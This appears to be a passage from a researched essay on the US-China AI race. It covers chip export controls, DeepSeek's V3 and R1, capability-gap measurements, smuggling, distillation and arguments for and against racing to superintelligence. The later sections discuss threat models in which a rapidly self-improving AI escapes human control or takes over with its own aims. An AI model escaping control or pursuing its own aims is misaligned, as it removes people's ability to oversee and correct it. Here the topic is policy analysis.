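His host, Nathan Labenz, thought the justification for the controls had kept growing. By his account, supporters first wanted to deny China military uses of AI, then frontier models, and by 2025 some hoped mainly that America could run ten times as many AI workers. He wondered when that would become an attempt to hold back China's whole economy. Sullivan denied any wish to deprive Chinese patients of AI doctors. He may well have meant it, but Chinese officials had to plan around the restriction whatever its intent, which is a new form of the security dilemma.

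### Short timelines, fast takeoff and decisive advantage

Transformer identifies three ideas that became popular in American policy circles after ChatGPT's release. Together they gave Americans who broadly wanted to stay ahead of China a reason to reach AGI first.

"Short timelines" is the belief that AGI may be only a few years away. Sullivan was not certain of this, but he thought transformative AI within a couple of years was a distinct possibility and that the government had to plan for it. The controls can only delay China, so their value depends on when AGI arrives. A five-year delay would cover the period that matters if AGI arrives in 2027, but by 2040 China may have its own advanced chip industry, which American restrictions will have helped to motivate.

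"Fast takeoff" means that progress would speed up abruptly once recursive self-improvement began. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the number and ability of human experts would no longer limit the pace, and that AI might relieve shortages of computing power by designing better chips.

The faster AI improves, the larger the gap in capability that a small lead produces. Suppose two countries follow the same path, one six months behind the other. If capability doubles every year, the leader's AI is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. If it doubles every month, the leader's is 64 times as capable. But in both cases the follower reaches any given level six months later, so the leader has to use those months to pull further ahead or to stop its rival.

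The third idea, decisive strategic advantage, explains that step. In the view Amadori and colleagues describe, a leader with sufficiently advanced AI could develop effective missile defences, huge swarms of coordinated drones, or cyberattacks that disable a rival's nuclear forces. It could then use threats or attacks to force every other country to stop its AI programme. People who hold this view also assume that the leader can control its own superintelligence, rather than being the first to lose control of one.

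The argument for haste is much weaker if any one of these ideas is wrong. If takeoff is gradual, for example, the second country gets something nearly as good a little later. But someone who believes all three will see a rival's success as close to a catastrophe, which is high enmity in the 2013 model's terms.

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued publicly that democracies should keep a lasting lead in AI. By January 2025, according to Transformer, Axios reporters were writing that every background conversation with Biden's top officials came back to China and staying ahead of it in AI. Sullivan says he wants the United States to win the race to AGI. He also rejects regime change in China as a goal, and he started talks with Beijing on the risks of AI. The administration never announced a national programme to build AGI.

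### A "Manhattan Project-like program"

On 19 November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 members approved. Congress set up the commission in 2000 to study the security effects of trade with China, and it can only advise.

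The commissioners wanted long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX" rating for the equipment. DX is the highest priority rating for American defence orders, and suppliers must fill DX orders before any others. Neither measure deals with keeping an AGI under control. The comparison with the Manhattan Project is also loose. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) still found less secrecy and fewer technology controls around AI than there had been in the nuclear arms race.

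Commissioner Jacob Helberg, who also advised the chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, told Reuters the reason was that "China is racing towards AGI" (Martina and Tong, 2024).

The commission's chapter on technology contains good evidence that China wanted to lead in AI and depend less on foreigners, a broader aim than building AGI. It cites AlphaGo's victory over Ke Jie, the 2017 plan, Premier Li Qiang's announcement of an "AI+" initiative to spread digital technology through the economy, subsidies for chips, Huawei's attempts to match Nvidia, and military work on autonomous vehicles and decision-making. The commissioners also found that the United States was ahead in models, advanced chips and total compute. A comfortable lead is normally a reason to take more care, as in the 2013 model.

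The journalist Garrison Lovely published a critique on the day the report came out. He found only a handful of references to AGI in the report's 793 pages, all in the recommendation to race for it, and nothing to support Helberg's claim. He compared the 2017 plan's target for the size of the industry in 2030 with commercial forecasts and concluded that it implied ordinary growth. He also listed technical mistakes, such as references to a "ChatGPT-3" that never existed. He found the commission's definition of AGI incoherent because it covers systems "as good as" people yet requires them to surpass the sharpest minds at every task.

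Lovely was reminded of the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. New intelligence showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the Americans dozens. By then, the warnings had helped John F. Kennedy win the presidency and justified a large build-up.

Lovely's critique does not rule out that China was seeking AGI, and he did not claim that it did. A plan from 2017 is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately wanted after ChatGPT, and a muddled product name doesn't make a strategic judgement wrong. The commissioners had also received classified briefings and put some findings in a classified annex, so the public report may not contain all their evidence. But Lovely was right that the commission asked for an effort on a wartime scale without publishing evidence that China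 had begun one.

### How companies used the argument

Transformer's history of the race idea is based on *When the chips are down*, a study of company lobbying that Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors published in April 2026. The study traces the race argument through congressional testimony, advertisements, white papers and policy submissions, and compares it with what each company wanted from the government at the time.

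Mark Zuckerberg provided an early example in 2018, when he warned senators about Chinese competitors. He was testifying after the Cambridge Analytica scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, and his company faced a real threat of new regulation. Two years earlier he had jogged around Tiananmen Square to win favour with the Chinese government.

Scale AI, which prepares training data and sells AI services to the armed forces, had more direct reasons to stress the rivalry. It won a $249 million deal with the Defense Department in 2022. Its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang told Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that America "must win the AI war".

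OpenAI's submission to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times and uses it to support every proposal. These include faster construction of data centres, more use of AI in government, and looser copyright limits on training data. At least some of these would probably have made sense even if China had no AI industry, and OpenAI probably proposed some of them mainly for other reasons.

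Companies also used competition with China as an argument against safety rules. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to test their most powerful models before release. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* observes that Biden's policy cleared the way for American AI companies while restricting chips for China, and that this ran parallel to the industry's lobbying.

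Companies made the argument when it suited them, but this history can't establish how many officials they persuaded. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, but his main stated objection was that it regulated models by their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. The companies also disagreed with each other. Anthropic asked for tighter chip controls to keep America ahead, while Nvidia called the controls "misguided" and said America wins by selling its technology to the world.

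Transformer's article accepts that some advocates are true believers with legitimate concerns. Some of the funding also came from a donor with no obvious way to profit from a race. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that works on global catastrophic risks, funded both CSET and the RAND Corporation, two of the institutions that shaped Biden's policy. It is also Transformer's main funder, so it has funded organizations on both sides of the argument.

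Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes elsewhere that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The story could still be true even if he is right about its origin. Shortly after publishing his warning about China, Aschenbrenner started a fund that invests mainly in chips, energy and data centres. His potential profit does not prove he was insincere, because someone who believed the warning might invest the same way.

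## January 2025 onwards: DeepSeek and the measured gap between the two countries

On 20 January 2025, two months after the US-China commission called for a race to AGI, DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasoned about as well as OpenAI's o1. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day. 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that publishes on AI risk, calls this the largest one-day loss in American stock-market history. Americans have argued ever since about how far behind China is and about how its companies stay so close with so few chips.

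### What DeepSeek built

DeepSeek built R1 on V3, a model it had released in December 2024. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called V3 the real innovation of the two. Most of V3's new features made it cheaper to train and run.

V3 has 671 billion parameters, but according to DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word). This design, called a "mixture of experts", splits much of the network into small sub-networks, or experts, and sends each token to a few of them. Some experts often get too many tokens while others get too few. Developers had corrected this by adding a penalty to the training objective, which can make the model worse. DeepSeek relied mainly on adjusting the scores used to select experts, lowering an expert's score when it is overloaded and raising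 it when it is underused. This adjustment does not affect how much the expert's output counts.

V3 also saves memory by storing a compressed record of the text it has already read. It does much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which DeepSeek wrote that nobody had shown to work on such a large model before. Its chips exchange results while they calculate instead of stopping to do so, which mattered because DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, the chips whose connections Nvidia had slowed to satisfy the American rules of 2022.

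R1 added a second stage of training, reinforcement learning. The model attempts problems whose answers a computer can check, such as maths or programming problems, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. The survey *LLMs4All* (2025) rates R1 as equal to o1, which OpenAI had previewed in September 2024. Amodei thought this stage had probably cost DeepSeek very little. DeepSeek also let users read the model's reasoning, which OpenAI did not, and he suspected that this explained much of the attention R1 received.

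### The $6 million figure

DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million. It counted the hours its chips had worked and assumed a rent of $2 an hour for each:

| Stage of training | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Main training, on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Final training to answer users well | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
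| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The figure is believable, since *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses standard rules about model size and data to predict about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to what DeepSeek reported. But the figure covers only the cost of renting chips for the final training run. It leaves out salaries and, as DeepSeek stated, earlier research and trial experiments.

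Amodei cited reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 Nvidia Hopper-generation chips, which he valued at around $1 billion. Training V3 used about 4% as many chips. He said Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a comparable American model, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, so newspapers that compared DeepSeek's $6 million with American "billions" were comparing the cost of one training run with the spending of whole companies.

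He also thought that V3 was roughly as cheap as anyone should have expected. By his guess, the cost of reaching a given level of ability fell about fourfold a year, and V3 was somewhat weaker than Sonnet. Together, these meant V3 should have cost about an eighth as much, or $5 million if Sonnet had cost $40 million, for example. The surprise was that a Chinese company had shown the saving first.

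### Two opposite lessons

Investors sold Nvidia because they feared that cheaper models would need fewer chips. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 AI's "Sputnik moment", the name Kai-Fu Lee had already given AlphaGo. Many people, including Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, concluded that the chip controls had failed, because China had such a model despite America's attempt to deny it the means to build one.

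Amodei thought the controls mattered more than before. He thought that when training gets cheaper, developers spend as much or more to get a better model. He expected AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to need millions of chips. If China couldn't get the chips, only America and its allies would have such systems, and might use them to build better ones and make a temporary lead permanent. If China could get them, both sides would have such systems, and China might put more of its talent and industry into military uses. He did not think China could smuggle enough chips, because it is possible to hide $1 billion of trade but hard to hide $10 billion.

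Each man's conclusion suited his company, since Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic competes with DeepSeek. Amodei had the better argument on whether V3 proved the controls useless. Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until October 2023, so V3 mostly shows what DeepSeek could do under the first, looser version of the rules. Amodei's larger argument is less certain because it depends on recursive self-improvement giving the leader a decisive strategic advantage.

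### Turning benchmarks into months

Most claims about the gap rest on benchmarks, which are sets of test questions with known answers. A single benchmark is useful only for a while, because early models fail nearly all of it and later ones get nearly all of it right. Epoch AI, a research group, therefore combines dozens of them in its Capabilities Index. The index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark follows a curve:

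score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty gets half the marks. Epoch chooses the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores at once. The models don't all have to take the same tests, as long as there is enough overlap. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch set them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) 130 points and GPT-5 (August 2025) 150.

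A lag in months is the time since an American model first did as well as a given Chinese one. DeepSeek-V3.2, released on 1 December 2025, scores 144.6 points. OpenAI's o3 reached 146.8 in mid-April 2025, so V3.2 was about seven and a half months behind. This figure is imprecise because Epoch's range for V3.2 runs from 141 to 147 points. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, so a six-point range equals about five months of progress. Releases are also irregular. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to compare smooth lines fitted to each country's models, because using the nearest rival above or below distorts the gap.

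From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months on Epoch's index, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported an Epoch estimate that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 trailed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 by six to seven months. The article added that newer American models had probably widened the gap.

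In September 2026 Trump claimed that the US led China by a year or more. The gap was that large at its widest point since 2023, but the gap Epoch measured in 2026 was well below that. Trump's former AI adviser, David Sacks, put the lead at six to nine months.

### Why other measures disagree

Two government agencies also measured the gap in months, and they disagreed more about its trend than its size. In May 2026, the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

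Other analysts found almost no gap. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called it "effectively closed" because the best American model led by only 2.7% in March (Business Today, *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows*). In October, Bloomberg Intelligence measured a 3% gap on the LiveBench benchmark, where DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4 (Mint, *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*). A few weeks later, however, the best Chinese model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best American one scored 65, a difference of 28%.

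Epoch's curve helps to explain this. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.1, a model that improves from 140 to 150 points of capability raises its score from 50% to 73%. An improvement from 160 to 170 raises it only from 88% to 95%. Near the top of any test, a large difference in capability produces only a small difference in score, so a gap of 3% may represent months of progress or almost none.

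An average score can also hide weaknesses. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2026 but had dropped to ninth by mid-September. That July, the British and American institutes also tested its ability to attack computer systems, as described in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On a test of exploiting 41 known flaws in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 scored 32% and the leading American models scored 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The American models took full control of the target in 20 cases, while Kimi K3 never did.

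Developers can also tune a model to do well on familiar tests. CAISI found that V4 did worse in private testing than DeepSeek's own report suggested. The blogger gleech, who compared results on old and new versions of the same tests, says that Chinese models may cope less well with unfamiliar tasks, but calls the method rough. An index also leaves out models that companies in either country have not released.

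### How much less compute

80,000 Hours says the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. The two figures probably count different things. American companies own data centres abroad, so counting by owner raises their share, and Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* leaves smuggled chips out of its count of Chinese compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

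Even a sixteenfold shortage of compute need not mean a long delay. If better methods make compute four times as productive each year, as Amodei guessed, and the leaders also quadruple their compute each year, their effective compute grows sixteenfold in a year. A company with the same methods and a sixteenth of the compute would then be one year behind. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that compute alone would produce a lag of about 13 months. The measured lag is half that, so the difference of about half a year needs another explanation.

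The calculation assumes that Chinese companies know the leaders' methods. To a large extent they do, because much of the research is public. V3 is a Transformer, a design that Google researchers published in 2017, and its 8-bit training also builds on published work. China also has plenty of skilled people. More than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degrees there, although many now work for American companies. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, cites research on 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 of whom were still at such institutions six years later. She also doubts the popular argument that China's abundant electricity will decide the outcome, because electricity cannot replace missing chips.

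### Where China's chips come from

By the end of 2027, about two-thirds of Chinese AI compute will come from American chips, according to 80,000 Hours. Epoch estimates that Huawei, the main domestic supplier, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Taiwan's TSMC earlier made about 3 million chip dies for Huawei through a Chinese front company, in breach of US export controls, according to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025). RAND estimates that the dies' combined computing power equals that of about 1 million H100s.

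Chinese companies have bought many American chips legally. In 2026 they acquired more than a million Nvidia graphics cards normally used for games and design, which fall just below the export limits.

Epoch estimates that smugglers also moved chips equivalent to 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all Chinese compute. Amodei had thought a million chips might be physically difficult to smuggle, so he may have been too confident about enforcement.

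Renting chips abroad has been the largest channel, and it doesn't require any chips to enter China. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives holding the training data for a model. They had rented about 300 servers there and planned to fly home with the trained model. Tencent has a deal to rent chips from the American company Oracle, and ByteDance runs a cluster in Norway.

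### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Developers routinely do this with their own models. DeepSeek, for example, used outputs from an early R1 to improve V3's reasoning. American companies object when a competitor collects their models' answers on a large scale, against their terms of use. OpenAI made such an accusation on 12 February 2026 and Anthropic did on 23 February, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use*.

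Anthropic gave the most detailed evidence. In Senate testimony that April, the policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) summarised its evidence that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Wildeford recounts in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to spell out the reasoning behind its answers. Anthropic later accused Alibaba of holding 151 million exchanges with Claude in three months.

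The US government also took up the accusation. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in an April memo that distillation let foreign companies release products that seem to match American ones on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost (quoted by ASIS International). On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA jointly accused Chinese developers of "malicious" distillation.

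Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that they owe their progress to this technique. A reply from Fudan University in Shanghai objects that American policymakers have turned a neutral technique into a matter of theft and national security. The technique is ordinary, but that doesn't answer the evidence about thousands of accounts, which comes from the companies' own records and is hard for outsiders to check.

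It is harder to say how much the copying helped. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that distillation closes about half the gap and is equivalent to having four times as many chips. This fits the rough calculation above, in which four times the compute saves six months. Beren (2026) strongly disagrees in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*. He accepts that a stronger model's outputs are an excellent way to get a new model started on reasoning, but thinks they are far from the main cause of Chinese progress.

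The volumes partly support him. If each of the 16 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion, or 0.2% of the tokens used in V3's main training. Copied answers can't replace that training, though a small amount of very good reasoning may help a great deal at the end of it.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what Chinese companies can do with their own chips, people and data from what they get from the United States. A company can't copy a model that doesn't exist yet, so distillation helps China follow closely but is a poor way to get ahead. Anthropic strengthened its defences in October 2026, and DeepSeek is reportedly having trouble as a result. Tom's Hardware suggests that the lag could grow to nine months. If it does, the estimate from the Institute for Progress will look better than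 Beren's, except that Washington tightened the chip rules only weeks later.

### The chip controls from 2025 to 2026

The Trump administration first reversed itself over the H20, the weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China. In April 2025 it required a licence, which stopped sales. In July it promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from those sales. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip. R1 had made the H20 more important than one would expect from its low performance score, because the chip is relatively good at running models and reinforcement learning requires a model to generate huge numbers of trial answers.

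The next dispute was about the H200, whose performance score is nearly seven times the H20's. Tarun Chhabra, who had helped shape Biden's controls, was by then Anthropic's head of national security. In his Senate testimony in early December, *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), he praised the administration for keeping Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips from China and warned it against selling the H200. Within a week, Trump announced that he would allow the sales.

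An anonymous industry guide, siliconeposh's *Geopolitics & The Chip Wars* (2026), gives the terms of the January 2026 rule. US officials would consider each sale separately, the US government would take 25%, and shipments to China could not exceed half of those to American customers. Beijing told its companies to hold off buying, to protect Chinese chipmakers.

Huang had argued that selling to China would keep its developers dependent on American technology. The case against these sales grew stronger in 2026 because chips were scarce. In May, CNAS (2026) described chip production as a binding limit on the growth of AI compute, so a chip sold to China was one an American buyer could have used.

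Renting remained legal until November. The Commerce Department had long advised that its rules didn't cover providing computing power as a service, since the customer receives no chip. It reversed that position on 16 November 2026. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide a Chinese-headquartered company with more than 12 million points of total processing performance, a measure that the 2022 rules applied to single chips. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) equates this to about 750 H100s or H200s. The limit applies across linked data centres, and operators who already exceed it have 90 days to get a licence.

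The rule also covers training a model on a Chinese company's behalf, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Most chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil will need a licence too.

The threshold would probably have caught the engineers with the suitcases, whose 300 servers held about 2,400 chips at the usual eight per server. But a lab could still repeat V3's full training on 750 H100s in about five months, so the rule restricts frontier work much more than it restricts the kind of model that caused the panic of January 2025.

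The rule may face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had earlier backed a bill to give it this power, apparently believing it needed one. The department also announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release, which WilmerHale reads as a sign of disagreement inside the government.

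China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule, according to the state newspaper Global Times (2026), but Xi still met Trump in Shenzhen three days later. By the end of the month, Zhipu had reportedly delayed new models because it lacked chips, while data centres elsewhere in Asia had spare capacity. DeepSeek is trying to move to Huawei's chips. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can perform 2 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin.

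## The strategic debate since 2024: race, deter or cooperate

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had fired, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page series of essays. In the chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that the United States and its allies must reach superintelligence first. In October Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a coalition of democracies to "use AI to achieve robust military superiority". In November the US-China commission asked for a Manhattan Project, which Aschenbrenner had already argued for. Critics answered that such a race would endanger the countries it was meant to protect. By March 2025 a third camp wanted the great powers to deter each other from trying to reach superintelligence first.

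### The case for racing

The case has five premises:

1. AGI is near. Aschenbrenner thought it "strikingly plausible" by 2027, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. Demis Hassabis has put human-level AI three to five years away, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note in *Against racing to AGI* (2025).
2. Whoever reaches it first gains a decisive advantage. Aschenbrenner expected "complete dominance" over countries without superintelligence. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", after the year in which the Soviet Union collapsed.
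3. China will pursue AGI whatever the United States does. Aschenbrenner wanted Washington to plan for an all-out Chinese effort, though he did not think Beijing had begun one. Jacob Helberg of the US-China commission said it had.
4. A democratic victory would be better for the world. Amodei and Sam Altman of OpenAI both hold this view, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz has called Chinese dominance the greatest single risk of AI.
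5. A country can move fast and still be safe enough. Aschenbrenner considered it difficult but "probably doable" to make superhuman AI act as its developers intend, in the words of an online *Summary of Situational Awareness*.

Aschenbrenner's main example of a decisive advantage is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, with about as many troops and tanks as the American-led coalition. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner put the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years. He thought superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of two or three years would be as decisive. He thought such a lead might even make it possible to defeat nuclear forces, since better sensors could find submarines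 and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each missile.

Aschenbrenner thought China could compete by building faster and stealing what it could not invent. China had added about as much generating capacity in ten years as the United States has in total, and he judged security at American laboratories so poor that theft would be almost trivial. He was less accurate about chips. He expected electricity and construction to limit the largest projects, and saw a good chance that China would mass-produce adequate chips within a few years. In 2026, Huawei's output is still tiny compared with Nvidia's. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds the forecasts about computing and energy more convincing than those about politics, because Washington responded by making commercial deals and loosening export controls instead of tightening security as Aschenbrenner had expected.

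Aschenbrenner dismissed a treaty as a solution. He argued that a government that took the dangers of superintelligence seriously would also see the advantage of building it first, and could break the agreement at any moment by letting its AI start improving itself. He wanted the democracies to win a comfortable lead and then impose safety rules on everyone else. As a precedent, he cited the United States' offer to help other countries with peaceful uses of nuclear power if they gave up nuclear weapons. He expected some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, according to the chapter summaries that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024) published for one of his talks.

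### Would a rival wait to lose?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) assumes for the sake of argument that the winner of the race would gain a decisive advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. A government that saw a rival getting close would then expect losing to leave it at the rival's mercy, even if it had nuclear weapons. It would therefore have reason to attack the rival's data centres and chip factories with cyber or conventional weapons, perhaps even small nuclear ones, and it would have to do so before the rival finished.

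They find only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war. China might not have noticed what was at stake, but then there would be no race. The United States might keep its project secret, but the project would need so much electricity, equipment and skilled labour that China would probably find out. Or China might think it could win, which would require a contest too close for either side to spend time on safety. Better security could stop China from keeping up by stealing the work, as Soviet spies did from the original Manhattan Project, but it would also give China more reason to attack.

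An advocate of racing can reply that a head start is most valuable before Beijing takes AGI seriously, as Aschenbrenner expected it to do later. He also thought a close race would be more dangerous than a clear lead, because both sides would keep inventing weapons that undermine deterrence.

Critics of racing also give reasons to doubt that war would follow. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote with Matthew Rendall in October 2026, names three dangers: a rival may get ahead, the race may cause a war, and people may lose control of the AI. The paper concedes that preventive war looks unlikely for now. Leaders who have never seen superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a large programme, and it is hard to imagine a government bombing a nuclear-armed country over what looks like harmless research.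 But the United States did risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis to prevent a shift in the balance of power, and Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, gives the two countries another place to fight. Preventive war would become much more likely once one country's AI was visibly improving itself, which is also when the race is supposed to pay off.

### How large a lead would have to be

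Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that reaching AGI first would be enough for a country to dominate its rivals. If AI progress were measured in levels, a country at level 30 might easily defeat one at level 15, but not one at level 29. Armies took a long time to absorb past general-purpose technologies, and military strength still depends heavily on having large numbers of weapons. A large lead would also be hard to gain because rivals could steal the technology. On a common five-point scale of computer security, where the top level can withstand the best-funded state attackers, experts generally place AI companies at two or three.

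The usual reply is that AI systems doing AI research would quickly open a wide gap. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does research at 100 times human speed. Even if overall progress became only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. At that rate, the roughly seven-month gap between Chinese and American models would equal almost six years of progress at the old speed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that developers would also be most likely to lose control of AI during such rapid progress, and that an AI nobody controls gives no country an advantage.

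The United States could also lose the race. Aschenbrenner replies that it would be more likely to lose if it didn't try, and that it could protect its lead by securing its laboratories. The United States would start as the favourite because it has far more chips. But until its companies can stop a determined intelligence service from stealing their work, some of the money it spends on racing will also speed up China's progress.

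### Whether a lead buys safety

Aschenbrenner valued a lead partly because it would give the United States time to pause. He thought the country might have to stop for six months during an intelligence explosion to make sure it could control its systems, which would be possible with a two-year lead but not a two-month one. The gap of six to eight months that several analysts measured in 2026 would allow one such pause and leave almost no lead afterward. The government would also have to want the pause, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would do what people intend.

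A better argument for speed is that slowing AI down would also slow safety research, because safety researchers need powerful models to study and may need them to do much of the work. OpenAI once planned to build an automated researcher that would make its more powerful successors safe, but it disbanded the team responsible in 2024.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that stronger models help safety research, but argue that haste leaves less time to study each one. If development goes twice as fast, each generation of models is the best available for half as long, and researchers learn less from it before a more dangerous one replaces it. Much safety research also consists of tests that show a developer when to stop, and these are of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping.

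Technical success would also prevent only one of the five catastrophes they consider, a takeover by AI with its own aims. A perfectly obedient AGI could still help a small group seize power or provoke a rival into a preventive war. Rapid change might break one institution after another, or people might gradually hand over so many decisions to AI that they could not take them back.

Anyone who believes AI would give the winner a decisive advantage should worry more about losing control of it. Katzke and Futerman reason that AI would have to improve extremely fast to outpace every rival, which would leave very little time to develop controls. An AI that could defeat every army would also be the most dangerous one to lose control of. The best answer from advocates of racing is that American caution can't protect Americans from a Chinese AI that escapes human control. That is true, but it justifies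 racing only if China would keep going even if the United States held back.

The claim that a democratic victory is better has a problem if superintelligence can be controlled. The few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over other Americans that America had over China, and Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup far easier. A race would add to the danger, because a hurried, secret project leaves no room for public oversight. Aschenbrenner recognized that the temptation to abuse this power would be terrible, but hoped the American constitution would restrain the people who held it. He may still be right that a Chinese victory would be worse, since the Communist Party starts with fewer checks on its power and could use robot police to make its rule permanent, but both outcomes would be bad if the constitution failed.

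### What the race argument does to regulation

Talk of a race can weaken safety rules long before anyone builds AGI. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country has to give up oversight of AI to win. The sacrifice makes sense only if a technological lead lasts, rules slow developers down a lot, and the extra speed adds more to national security than the lost oversight takes away.

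Abiri finds the argument throughout American politics. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". That May the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, but it never became law. OpenAI told the government that state rules could undermine national security, and proposed a voluntary partnership instead.

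The race also affects AI policy in other countries. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the AI industry, and the US government pressed its allies to loosen their rules. Abiri thinks such competition has reduced international AI agreements to statements of principle.

A draft of China's 2023 rules on generative AI would have required companies to get a licence before offering any service. The final version dropped this requirement but kept the security assessments and the political controls on content. Abiri accepts that the evidence about Beijing's motives is circumstantial. A government that mainly wanted its companies to sell more AI products might have made the same change.

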